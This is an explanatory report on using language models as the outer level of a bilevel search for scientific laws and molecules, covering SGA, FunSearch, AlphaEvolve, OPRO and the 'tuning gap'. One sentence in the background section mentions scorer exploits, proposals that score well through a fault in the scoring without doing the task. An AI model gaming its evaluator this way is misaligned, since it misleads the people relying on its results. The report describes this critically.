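# Scientific discovery with language models as two-level optimisation: how hypotheses are proposed, fitted, revised and checked

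## Background: hypotheses that a computer can score

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2023, researchers have used such models in searches for scientific laws, mechanisms and molecules. The model writes a candidate law, and a numerical method adjusts the numbers in it to fit the data as closely as it can. A measure of the fit is then added to the text from which the model writes its next candidate. The search over forms of the law therefore contains a search over the numbers in each form. Mathematicians call such a nested problem bilevel, or two-level, optimisation.

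### From an idea to a number

In this report, a hypothesis is a candidate explanation or design in a form that a computer can score: an equation, a program, a mechanism such as a chain of chemical reactions, or a molecule. The procedure works only on hypotheses in such a form. No program can compare the statement "falling bodies speed up" with a table of measurements, even though the idea is sound.

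Suppose a ball dropped from a tower has fallen 5 metres after one second, 20 after two and 45 after three. Let x be the time in seconds and y the distance in metres. One hypothesis is y = ax², and another is y = bx. They differ in structure, the discrete part of a hypothesis, such as whether x is squared. The letters a and b are parameters, the numbers that a structure leaves free, and they can vary continuously.

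To compare the two, the search needs a score, a single number by which it ranks hypotheses. A score where lower is better is usually called a loss. A common loss is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between prediction and measurement. With a = 5, the square law fits all three points and its loss is zero. The straight line's lowest possible loss is about 45, at b ≈ 12.9. But if a is guessed to be 1, the square law's loss is about 523, far worse than the line's. A fair comparison of structures therefore needs the best parameters for each.

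The same division applies to less tidy cases. In a molecule, the structure is the set of atoms and the bonds between them, and the parameters can be the atoms' positions in space. In a program, the structure is the logic of the code. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) writes each candidate equation as a short Python function that takes the data and a list of unspecified numbers, which a standard optimiser fills in. The score is the negative mean squared error, so higher is better.

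Many hypotheses need a simulator, a program that works out their predictions when the measured quantity cannot be calculated directly. For example, a hypothesis may be a rule for how strongly a material resists stretching, while the measured quantity is the position of a lump of that material two seconds after it hits the floor. The simulator takes the rule and its parameters, computes the lump's motion in small steps, and returns positions to compare with a recording.

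A good score is limited evidence for a hypothesis. Infinitely many formulas pass exactly through any finite set of points, so Shojaee and colleagues also ask that an equation be concise, interpretable and accurate on data not used in the fit. The score is also often a computable proxy for what the scientist wants, such as a drug's predicted activity in place of its measured activity. Some proposals are scorer exploits, which score well because of a fault in the scoring and do not do the task.

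### One search inside another

The general form of a bilevel problem, which Dong (2026) sets out in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, has two objectives. Let x now stand for the outer choice and y for the inner one, in place of time and distance:

choose x to minimise F(x, y*), where y* is the y that minimises f(x, y) for that x.

In the example of the ball, x is the structure ("square law" or "straight line"), y is the value of a or b, and F and f are the same mean squared error. F and f can also differ, and then the nesting changes the answer. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) gives a small case that can be solved by hand. In the notation used here, F(x, y) = xy − 2x + 1 and f(x, y) = (y − x)². For any given x, the inner loss is smallest at y = x. Substituting this into F gives x² − 2x + 1, or (x − 1)², so the solution is x = 1 and y = 1. Without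 the inner problem, minimising F over x and y together has no solution, because with y = 0, F falls without limit as x grows.

*DARTS* is about neural architecture search, the most familiar earlier use of this formula in machine learning. A neural network is a web of simple numerical operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect, is the structure, and its weights are the parameters. The inner problem is to train the weights of a given architecture on one set of data. The outer problem is to choose the architecture whose trained network has the lowest loss on a second, held-out set. Dong explains that the closely related problem of choosing training settings uses two sets because, with only one, the outer level could pick the settings that overfit it.

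Architectures are discrete, but the usual fitting methods need quantities that vary smoothly. Liu and colleagues get round this by blending candidate operations. For image networks they list eight by hand, including several kinds of filter, an operation that takes averages, one that takes maximums, and "no connection". Every link in the network starts as a weighted blend of all eight. The search adjusts the blend by small steps in the direction that lowers the loss, and at the end it keeps only the strongest operations. Fully training the network's weights after each adjustment would take too much computation, so the method approximates it with a single training step.

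This shortcut depends on the menu, and nobody can list every equation a physicist might want. With a language model in the outer role, there is no smooth blend to adjust, so the mathematical guarantees are weaker. Dong warns that convergence guarantees cover only the subproblem that a solver has solved, not open-ended scientific validity. "Bilevel optimisation" describes how the work is divided between the two levels, and does not guarantee that the search ends at the best hypothesis, let alone the true one.

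### What the language model contributes

In the searches discussed here, the outer level is the language model's search over structures, and the inner level is the numerical fitting of one structure's parameters. The model receives a prompt, which typically describes the problem, explains the variables, gives instructions and shows some earlier attempts. A proposal is one hypothesis that the model writes in reply and that is then scored. Scored proposals are kept in an archive, which the program running the search uses to build later prompts.

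A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The temperature setting controls how strongly the model favours the most likely pieces. Raising it makes the output more varied and less predictable.

Temperature affects a choice that every search faces, between exploiting and exploring. Exploiting means making small changes to hypotheses that already score well, and exploring means trying hypotheses unlike those already scored. For a falling ball, exploiting might mean adding a small correction for air resistance to ax², while exploring might mean trying an exponential. A search that only exploits can get stuck refining a mediocre structure, and one that only explores makes little use of its scores. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that a low temperature encourages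 small adaptations of earlier solutions, while a high one allows markedly different solutions.

These search methods should be compared with independent sampling, which means asking the model for many separate answers, with no feedback between them, and keeping the best. The search adds value only if it does better than that.

### From symbolic regression to AlphaEvolve

Computers searched for scientific laws long before language models existed. BACON, a family of programs by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, looked for ratios, products and differences that stay constant among measured quantities, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. For the falling ball, such a program could stop at y/x² because it equals 5 at every point. This task is now called symbolic regression, which means finding a concise formula that reproduces the given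 data and also holds for new data.

For decades the standard tool for finding formulas was genetic programming, which John Koza set out in 1992. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations such as plus or sine at the forks and variables and constants at the tips. The program randomly alters part of one tree or swaps branches between two, keeps the results that score better, and repeats. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review of the field, attributes the difficulty to both the large space of operations and the need to find the right constant. PySR, an open-source program presented in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), evolves expressions, simplifies them, and then optimises their unknown constants. This division into structure and parameters is older than its use with language models.

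Genetic programming scales poorly and has trouble incorporating prior knowledge, according to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026). It also relies on handwritten mutation rules to generate new structures. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that such rules are hard to design and may miss important properties of the subject.

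A language model can help with both problems. Its training text includes a great deal of science, so if a prompt explains that x is the displacement of a spring and v its velocity, the model can propose friction terms at the first attempt, whereas random mutation would find them only by chance. It also writes ordinary code, so the search is not limited to a fixed list of building blocks. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that programs make a much larger search space than trees do, and they rely on the model's scientific knowledge to keep the search in the useful parts of that space. Language models also produce plausible statements that are false, so the scoring has to catch their errors.

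Three systems from 2023 established the approach. The first was OPRO ("optimization by prompting"), introduced by Yang and colleagues in September. It gives a language model a plain-language description of the task and a list of past solutions with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and asks for better ones. OPRO has no rule for how to change a solution, so the model has to infer from the list what improves the score.

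In October, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) followed with *Eureka*, which searches for reward functions. A reward function is code that scores a robot's behaviour while the robot learns a task by trial and error. The language model receives the source code of a simulated environment and writes 16 reward functions per round. The simulator trains a robot controller with each one. The next prompt includes the best function and a written summary of how its components changed during training. This matches the general formula, since F measures success at the task and f is the reward that the controller maximises. However, the inner level fits the controller, not any constants in the reward function, which come from the language model.

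*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems that are "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". One example is the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line on a grid with three positions along each of n dimensions. The user supplies a scoring function and a starting program, which can be trivial. FunSearch draws two earlier programs from its archive, favouring short and high-scoring ones, places them in a prompt in order of score, and asks the model for the next version. It discards programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output, and scores and stores the rest. The result is a program that constructs the solution, which a mathematician can often read and learn from more easily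 than a list of points. FunSearch has no separate inner level to fit numerical values, because the model writes them into each program.

Researchers began combining language models with numerical fitting in the spring of 2024. LLM-SR applied this combination to symbolic regression in April. In May, *LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Scientific Generative Agent, which pairs a language model with a simulator, and named the arrangement bilevel, or two-level, optimisation.

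Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, on 14 May 2025. In both systems, a language model alters programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the better ones feed later prompts. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolves a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each scoring run must take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, can spend hours on a scoring run across many processors, and can optimise several scores at once. It typically needs thousands of samples from the language model, whereas FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve uses two language models, a fast one that supplies many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally supplies better ones.

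Similar open-source systems soon followed, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. Tamulevičius, an engineer at Google, has since announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available on Google Cloud. AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments and concentrate on mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems, where a machine can usually do the grading. A search for a drug or a new material can use the same loop only if a simulator or another proxy replaces the experiment.

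## The Scientific Generative Agent, step by step

Ma and colleagues presented the Scientific Generative Agent, or SGA, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They used it to infer a material's governing law from a record of its motion and to find molecules with a chosen electronic property. The language model was a "turbo preview" version of GPT-4. Far stronger models have since replaced it, so the results below show what the method did with the models of 2024.

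### The three equations

A simulator turns a hypothesis into a prediction:

y, z = Φ(θ; E)

Φ is the simulator, E is the structure and θ is the parameters. The letter y, which meant the inner choice in the general formula, now means the prediction. For a material, y is the position of every particle over time. The other output, z, holds extra observations that a human expert chose to record, such as the paths of the particles in one region.

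The language model turns earlier results into a new proposal:

E, Θ = LLM(earlier results; P)

P is the fixed part of the prompt. The earlier results cover K stored hypotheses, each with its loss L(y), its observations z and a record of how its fitting went. The reply contains a structure E and Θ, which specifies the numbers in E that can vary. The reply therefore determines both the formula and which of its numbers the inner level will fit. For molecules, the model doesn't select the free numbers, because they are always the three coordinates of each atom.

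The bilevel problem joins the two:

choose E and Θ to minimise L(y) at θ = θ̂, where θ̂ is the θ allowed by Θ that minimises L(y) for that E,

on condition that G(E, Θ) ≤ 0.

The condition on G means only that the simulator can run the proposal, and many proposals fail it. On one of the harder tasks in *Building World Models with Neural Physics* (Ma, 2025), 33 of 80 proposals ran successfully in the first round and 60 did in the fifth, added up over five repeated runs.

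Both levels use the same loss on the same record of motion, with no second set of data like the one in *DARTS*. The losses that Ma and colleagues report for materials therefore measure the fit to the same motion used for fitting in the inner level. The same group had used a stricter test a year earlier. In *Learning Neural Constitutive Laws From Motion Observations for Generalizable PDE Dynamics*, Ma, Chen and Deng (2023) trained neural networks inside a simulator on a single motion, then tested them on new shapes, new starting conditions and longer times.

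### One run of the algorithm

The user supplies a starting hypothesis as working code, such as a model of a simple elastic material. The program fits the hypothesis's parameters and adds it to the archive, which here is a list ranked by loss. It then runs five rounds.

At the start of each round, the program takes the five best hypotheses from the archive and writes them into the prompt with their feedback, putting the best one last. GPT-4 then produces 16 proposals, four at a temperature of 0.5 to exploit and twelve at 1.0 to explore. Each reply contains an analysis of every earlier attempt in the prompt, a plan in pseudocode, and the finished Python code. The program fits each proposal's parameters and adds the proposal to the archive with its loss. After five rounds and 80 proposals, it returns the hypothesis with the lowest loss.

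Ma and colleagues show the model five earlier hypotheses, whereas *Eureka* showed one. They show more because a larger set is more likely to contain code that the simulator can run, and because the model can combine parts of different attempts.

The fitting depends on a differentiable simulator, which computes both the loss and its gradient. The gradient is how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter increased slightly. An optimiser called Adam uses it to move all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The simulation then runs again with the new values, and the process repeats for many steps. The feedback includes the history of the loss over these steps. If the loss stalls at a high value however the parameters change, the structure is probably wrong.

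### From a linear material to a non-linear one

A constitutive law relates a material's deformation to the stress inside it. An elastic material returns to its original shape when the load is removed, while a plastic one keeps part of its new shape. A 3 × 3 matrix F, called the deformation gradient, describes the deformation at each point. If a block becomes 10 per cent longer in one direction and is otherwise unchanged, F has 1.1, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of F, written J, is the new volume divided by the old, which is 1.1 in this example.

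An elastic law takes F and returns a stress. A plastic law takes F and returns a corrected F, with the permanent part of the deformation removed. The simulator represents the material as a cloud of particles. At each small time step, it computes the stress in every particle from the elastic law, moves the particles, and applies the plastic law to each particle's updated F.

In task (a), the search starts from a linear elastic law, in which stress is proportional to strain, and has to match the motion of a non-linear material. The script for this task in the public code, *Scientific Generative Agent* (PingchuanMa, 2024), has "neohookean from linear" in its name, so the hidden law is a form of the neo-Hookean law, a textbook model of rubber.

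The model writes a short Python class with two functions. One declares the free numbers, which the text here calls a and b. The other computes the stress. In ordinary notation, the best law that Ma and colleagues print for this task is:

Y = exp(a) and ν = 0.49 × sigmoid(b)

μ = Y / (2(1 + ν)) and λ = Yν / ((1 + ν)(1 − 2ν))

stress = λ(J − 1)H + μ(F − H/J)Fᵀ

Y is Young's modulus, which measures stiffness, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows as it stretches. Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped, and H is the inverse of Fᵀ.

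The language model wrote all of these lines, and the simulator fits only a and b. The printed code has a = 13.03 and b = −1.99, which give a stiffness of about 456,000 and a Poisson's ratio of about 0.059. The model copied a and b from the feedback on an earlier fit, as instructed in the prompt, so that the next fit could start from those values.

How the model declared the two numbers also helps the fitting. Because Y is an exponential, the stiffness stays positive for any value of a that the optimiser tries. The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so ν stays below 0.49 and never reaches 0.5, where the formula for λ would divide by zero.

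The main change is to the stress, which was linear in the deformation in the starting law and is now quadratic because of the product of F and Fᵀ. The last line of the code seems to be missing a pair of brackets, since a comment describes multiplying the whole stress by Fᵀ but the code multiplies only the second term. With the brackets, H and Fᵀ would cancel in the first term and leave λ(J − 1), an equal pressure in all directions. Without them, the first term depends on which way the material is facing. For example, if a block shrinks by 10 per cent in one direction and then makes a quarter turn, the pressure in the plane of the turn becomes a twisting stress.

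This breaks two standard requirements. A stress table of this kind must be symmetric, and rotating an object should only rotate its stress. The fault barely affected the loss, probably because λ is only about 13 per cent of μ at the fitted values. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark of 118 problems drawn from published science, likewise concludes that a law can fit the data well without being scientifically valid.

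### Eight tasks

Tasks (b), (c) and (d) start from a purely elastic material, whose plastic law leaves F unchanged. The targets are a plasticine-like solid that follows von Mises plasticity, a granular material such as sand, and a weakly compressible fluid such as water. In all four material tasks, the target motion came from simulating a known law. SGA's tests contain no laboratory measurements, whereas the 2023 work on neural networks included a video of real dough.

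In tasks (e) to (h) the hypothesis is a molecule. Its structure is a line of text in SMILES, a standard notation for atoms and bonds, and its parameters are the atoms' positions. The targets concern the energies of two orbitals, the highest that electrons occupy (HOMO) and the lowest that is empty (LUMO). The target is a HOMO energy of 0 in task (e), a LUMO energy of 0 in (f), and a gap between the two of 0 in (g) and −2 in (h). The target gap can be negative because Ma and colleagues normalised the scale over a dataset of small molecules. If they did so in the usual way, 0 is the dataset's average and −2 is two standard deviations below it.

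They compared SGA with four other ways of using the same language model. Three are FunSearch, *Eureka* and OPRO, adapted to these tasks. The fourth is chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model five worked examples and asks it to reason step by step. They also ran SGA without its inner fit, so that the model had to choose every number itself. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Lower losses are better:

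| Task | Chain of thought | FunSearch | *Eureka* | OPRO | SGA without inner fit | SGA in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) rubber-like | 298.5 | 210.3 | 128.0 | 136.2 | 90.2 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (b) plasticine | 1,462.3 | 872.2 | 531.0 | 508.3 | 517.0 | 0.21 |
| (c) sand | 150.0 | 82.8 | 101.7 | 99.2 | 83.6 | 0.060 |
| (d) water | 384.1 | 139.5 | 150.1 | 128.8 | 68.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| (e) HOMO 0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 0.86 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
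| (f) LUMO 0 | 32.1 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| (g) gap 0 | 18.6 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| (h) gap −2 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Removing the inner fit raises the loss by a factor of more than a million on task (a), but only about three on task (g).

Ma and colleagues gave SGA, FunSearch, Eureka and OPRO the same number of proposals, 80. FunSearch ran 20 rounds of four, and Eureka and OPRO ran five rounds of 16. Chain-of-thought prompting had a single round. SGA used more computation in the simulator, because every step of every fit needs a simulation and a gradient calculation, while scoring a baseline's proposal takes one simulation. The baselines also had to guess numbers, such as a stiffness of 456,000, without fitting them. As with the falling ball, one bad guess can make the right structure score worse than a wrong one.

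The table is therefore strong evidence that fitting the numerical parameters helps, but only weak evidence that SGA's way of searching over structures does. Ma and colleagues write that SGA without the inner fit is still statistically better than the baselines, but their results support this on only four of the eight tasks, (a), (d), (e) and (g). OPRO has a lower loss than this version of SGA on (b), as do FunSearch on (c) and (f) and all three search baselines on (h).

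A fairer comparison would give OPRO the same inner fit. The closest experiment in the SGA paper is a version of SGA that keeps the fit but makes every proposal at a temperature of 1.0. It equals the full system on task (d), beats it on (h) and does worse on the other six. The paper does not test independent sampling with the inner fit.

Five rounds were too few for the harder materials. In runs of 20 rounds, the loss on (b) fell from 0.21 to 0.0004 and the loss on (c) from 0.06 to 0.0025, but tasks (d) and (e) did not improve.

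### Did the search find the right laws?

The loss measures the error in the predicted motion, not how close the formula is to the hidden law. The printed solutions show that a formula can have a low loss and still differ from that law.

For the fluid in task (d), the search found the right structure. The printed law keeps any change in volume and discards any change in shape, as a simple model of a liquid should. It also has one extra term, which vanishes because the free number multiplying it is set to 0. The loss of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² is close to the smallest that ordinary computer arithmetic can distinguish from zero in such a simulation.

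The printed law for task (b) has the wrong structure. In von Mises plasticity, a material springs back until the stress that changes its shape passes a threshold, and beyond that it deforms permanently, regardless of changes in volume. The law the search found has no threshold, and the size of its correction depends only on the change in volume. If the material shears at constant volume, J stays at 1 and the correction is zero, even though in von Mises plasticity such shear can deform the material permanently. The loss still fell from more than 500 to about 0.2, so the law looks very successful if judged by its score alone.

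Ma and colleagues also compared SGA with established symbolic regression programs on task (a), and gave those programs an easier version of the task. SGA had to infer the law from the motion of the particles, while the regression programs received the true stresses directly, with each of the nine entries in the stress table as a separate problem. The comparison used R², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

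SGA reached 0.9990. The best of the 14 established methods was Operon, a genetic programming system, with 0.9988 in the main table and 0.9968 in an appendix. The main table's figures for four other methods match the appendix's figures for the next method down the list, so one column may be off by a row. SGA comes first in either version. Its margin is small, but it had much less direct information to work from. Its score falls slightly short of 1, as one would expect from a formula with a misplaced bracket.

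For the molecule tasks, the traditional baseline was ChemGE, which evolves a population of molecules without a language model. SGA's losses were lower on all four tasks, by a factor of about 37 on (e) and about 3 on (g) and (h). ChemGE had much lower losses than every language-model baseline on all four.

### The imaginary material

GPT-4's training text almost certainly included the neo-Hookean law, von Mises plasticity and the standard models of sand and water. In task (a), a comment in the model's code describes part of the formula as neo-Hookean. To test whether SGA was discovering laws or recalling them, Ma and colleagues created an imaginary material by mixing the laws for von Mises plasticity (50 per cent), granular material (30 per cent) and weakly compressible fluid (20 per cent).

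SGA reached a loss of 0.0013 on this material, compared with 89.1 for *Eureka*, 98.0 for OPRO and 105.0 for FunSearch. SGA's simulated motion looked almost identical to the target.

The model could not have recalled the finished mixture from a textbook, because no textbook contains it. But it could have recalled relevant pieces, since all three ingredients are well-known laws and are also the targets of tasks (b), (c) and (d). The inner level could then have adjusted the numbers until the motion matched. The baselines can't show whether this happened, because they lacked the inner fit on this task too. A low loss also doesn't mean that SGA worked out how the mixture was made. The printed solution has two free numbers, described in its comments as corrections for resistance to changes in volume and in shape, and Ma and colleagues do not compare its formula with the mixture.

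One imaginary material is also a very small sample. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of the hand-made problems used to test both SGA and LLM-SR, and introduces 239 problems designed to prevent simple recall. Of these, 111 are known physics equations solved for a different variable, which gives correct but unfamiliar formulas. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones.

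SGA did poorly. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it found the right form for 9.9 per cent of the rearranged equations, compared with 31.5 per cent for LLM-SR. The same model scored 7.2 per cent when it saw only the problem description, without data. SGA found none of the right formulas for the problems about stress and strain in materials, but on about 36 per cent of these problems its predictions were within 10 per cent of the truth at every test point.

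These results do not apply directly to the original system. The benchmark used smaller models than GPT-4, and it supplied tables of data, so SGA's ability to learn through a simulator was of little use. Shojaee is also the first author of LLM-SR, which performed best on the rearranged equations. Even so, SGA's low losses on its own tasks are weak evidence of how often it identifies an unfamiliar law.

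### Molecules scored by a learned predictor

UniMol, a neural network that predicts a molecule's properties from the positions of its atoms, scored the proposed molecules. Ma and colleagues used a version trained further on QM9, a public dataset of small molecules with calculated properties. They did not measure the proposed molecules' properties, and they report no synthesis and no separate quantum-mechanical calculations to check the predictions.

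Many of the proposed molecules are unlike any in QM9. That dataset contains molecules with at most nine atoms, not counting hydrogen, and those atoms are all carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine. SGA's prompt specifies at least eight atoms and encourages variety. Of the 20 best molecules listed for task (e), 14 contain chlorine, bromine, iodine or sulphur. The two that Ma and colleagues highlight have 12 atoms each, and both contain sulphur. A predictor's accuracy on molecules like those in QM9 is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on these proposals.

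One of the two also has a doubtful structure because its SMILES string, as written, gives a neutral sulphur atom three single bonds to carbon, when such an atom normally forms two. Ma and colleagues state that experts found the system's unexpected solutions reasonable, but do not describe how the experts judged them.

The inner level raises a further difficulty, because a chemist can choose which atoms to join but not where they settle, which depends on the forces between them. SGA starts from a plausible arrangement, computed with standard chemical software, and then adjusts the positions to bring the predicted property closer to the target. If it moves the atoms too far, the prediction applies to a shape that the real molecule would not hold. The results give only one loss per task, so a reader cannot tell how often this happened. The experiments do show that SGA can find inputs for which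 UniMol predicts the desired value.

### Cost, practical limits and successors

GPT-4 fees were about $10 per task, or roughly 12 cents per proposal. Ma and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. GPT-4 was the best overall, although Mixtral came first on two of the molecule tasks. All four models are now long out of date, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

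They acknowledge several other limits. The program runs the model's code without a filter, which could damage the computer. Fitting works well only if the simulator can compute gradients through that code, though they suggest that gradient-free optimisers could also work because there are few numbers to fit. It is hard to ensure that a person can interpret the solutions, even when the model adds comments. The system also cannot impose known physical rules on a proposal.

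Later work on materials has focused on the missing rules. *Constitutive scientific generative agent (CSGA)* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2025) adapts SGA to constitutive laws. According to *Automating modeling in mechanics* (2025), CSGA builds in assumptions, such as that the material behaves the same in all directions, and requires zero stress when there is no deformation. It outperformed SGA but was less accurate than neural networks that specialists had designed for the purpose.

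In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) have the language model design such networks itself, and add a second agent that checks each proposal against nine physical requirements. These include symmetric stress and correct behaviour under rotation, both of which SGA's printed law for task (a) violates. Adding the second agent raised the share of finished models that passed numerical tests of all nine requirements from 90 to 95 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 47 to 60 per cent with Kimi K2.5.

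## The inner level: fitting the numbers before judging the idea

The right law for the falling ball scored worse than a straight line when its number was badly guessed. The same thing happens in a smaller example, where y is 2, 8 and 18 when x is 1, 2 and 3. A language model proposes two hypotheses and guesses the number in each: y = ax² with a = 1, and y = bx with b = 5. Their mean squared errors, before and after fitting, are:

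| Structure | Error at the guess | Best value | Error at the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax² | 32.7 | a = 2 | 0 |
| y = bx | 7.3 | b ≈ 5.14 | 7.24 |

If the search ranks the hypotheses using the guessed numbers, the straight line beats the correct square law. The square law would have needed a guess between about 1.53 and 2.47 to come out ahead. The error also affects later proposals, because the program builds later prompts from the best-scoring hypotheses, and the model is then likely to propose variations on the line.

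In symbolic regression, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) recommends fitting before selection for this reason. *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes* (dos Reis, Caminha and Penna, 2024) tested a simple genetic programming system on ten problems, with seven fitting methods and with none. Without fitting, the system did not converge on any of the ten problems.

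*Efficient Constant Optimization for Symbolic Regression with GPU-Accelerated Tree-Based Genetic Programming* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fitting step to EvoGP, which otherwise sets constants only by random choice and mutation. With this step, EvoGP recovered the true equation on 10 of 18 problems, up from none. The problems all had constants inside non-linear functions, such as a decay rate inside an exponential, so the benefit may be smaller on easier equations. Fitting in every fifth round of the search worked as well as fitting in every round.

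### The tuning gap

Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, works out when guesses mislead a search. In Gallego's method, the language model writes a program with gaps for the numbers. For each gap, it gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a type (such as a whole number) and a suggested value that the inner solver starts from.

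Let f(E, θ) be the score of structure E with parameters θ, where higher is better. Let θ₀ be the model's guesses, and let best(E) be the highest score that E can reach with any allowed θ. The tuning gap is the score lost by guessing:

Δ(E) = best(E) − f(E, θ₀)

The gap is never negative. In the example above, if the score is minus the error, the gap is 32.7 for the square law and 0.1 for the line.

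Gallego's Proposition 1 follows from this definition. A search without fitting sees best(E) − Δ(E) in place of best(E). If A is the better structure and B the worse one, the search wrongly prefers B whenever

Δ(A) − Δ(B) > best(A) − best(B)

In the example, the left side is 32.6 and the right side is 7.2. A search with fitting avoids the error if its solver is accurate. If every fitted score is within ε of the best possible score for its structure, the search never ranks a structure above one that is better by more than 2ε. A solver may not be that accurate, because it may stop at values that are better only than nearby ones.

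The proposition also splits the expected benefit of fitting into two parts, on the simplifying assumption that a structure's gap is independent of its quality. Fitting helps the search select better structures, and it supplies better numbers for the one selected. Fitting during the search improves selection only when the gaps differ between structures. If every structure had the same gap, guessed numbers would rank them correctly, and a single fit at the end would recover the whole benefit.

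In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs from the middle of runs in which language models had chosen the numbers, and tuned each program's numbers with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the entire run, so much of the later search had apparently been slow numerical tuning. But these programs had already survived selection, so the experiment does not show how many good structures the runs had discarded because the models guessed their numbers badly.

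Gallego predicts that the benefit of fitting is proportional to the average gap. This is partly true by definition, since the benefit is the best fitted score minus the best unfitted one. If fitting raised every structure's score by 10, the average gap and the benefit would both be 10, even though the ranking would stay the same.

### Gallego's experiments

Gallego compared searches with and without fitting on three families of problem: writing optimisation algorithms, writing policies for cloud systems and a simulated game, and Bayesian inference. In all but the Bayesian tasks, each search made three proposals, and each fit had a budget of 100 evaluations. The results with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the language model include:

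| Task | Without fitting | With fitting | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin function (loss) | 19.2 | 0.33 | 10.6 |
| Schwefel function (loss) | 405 | 227 | 92.6 |
| Ellipsoid function (loss) | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0 | 418.6 |
| Scheduling, cheap restarts (dollars) | 97.4 | 87.6 | 18.8 |
| Scheduling, costly restarts (dollars) | 126.9 | 120.5 | 5.5 |
| Routing between clouds (dollars) | 213.3 | 168.7 | 11.7 |
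| Cleanup, hardest version (welfare, higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

The three named functions belong to the "meta-optimiser" tasks. The language model writes an algorithm to minimise a hidden function of two variables, and the inner level tunes the algorithm's settings, such as its step size. For the Rastrigin function, which has many dips where an algorithm can get stuck, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a method that jumps to a random nearby point every few dozen steps. Of the model's three proposals, this method had the highest loss at its guessed settings, 39.6, but the lowest after fitting, 1.57. The lowest loss from the search without fitting was 10.4.

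The ellipsoid is a stretched bowl with a single lowest point, and fitting had no practical benefit on it. With the model GLM-5.2, the search without fitting reached a lower loss (2.3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ against 3.0 × 10⁻²⁸), but both are effectively zero, and Gallego counts the result as a tie. Yet the ellipsoid has the largest average gap in the table, contrary to the prediction. Gallego explains that ambitious proposals with poor guesses can raise the average even when another proposal has already solved the problem.

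The scheduling task is to finish a computing job by a deadline, using cheap machines that the provider can withdraw or expensive ones that it guarantees. The routing task is to copy data to several data centres at low cost. Searches with fitting found cheaper solutions in all ten comparisons, by between 0.7 and 35 per cent. However, the gap was not always a good guide to the saving. With Claude Opus 4.8 and costly restarts, the average gap was only $1.50, but fitting lowered the cost by $11.50. The two searches ran separately, so they proposed different structures. Each made only three proposals, so some of the difference could be luck.

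These searches used a simple outer loop that keeps only the best structure so far. Gallego repeated eight of the scheduling, routing and Cleanup tests with GEPA, a more elaborate search in which the language model reflects on written feedback. The search with fitting did better on six. The search without fitting found solutions that cost 0.2 per cent less on one scheduling task and 5.4 per cent less on routing within a single cloud. Gallego calls both results ties and attributes them to chance in the selection of structures, but counts a 5.4 per cent margin in favour of fitting as a win. GEPA without fitting also reduced the cost of scheduling with low-overhead restarts to $65.90, well below the result of the simple loop with fitting. On that task the outer search mattered more than the fit, though GEPA also had a larger search budget.

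In Cleanup, simulated players can collect apples or clean a river, and apples stop growing if nobody cleans. The language model writes the rule that assigns these jobs, and the score is the players' total welfare. Fitting the rule's numbers led to higher welfare in all nine comparisons, across three models and three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, one rule had the lowest welfare of all the proposals with its guessed numbers (−0.10) and the highest after fitting (0.58).

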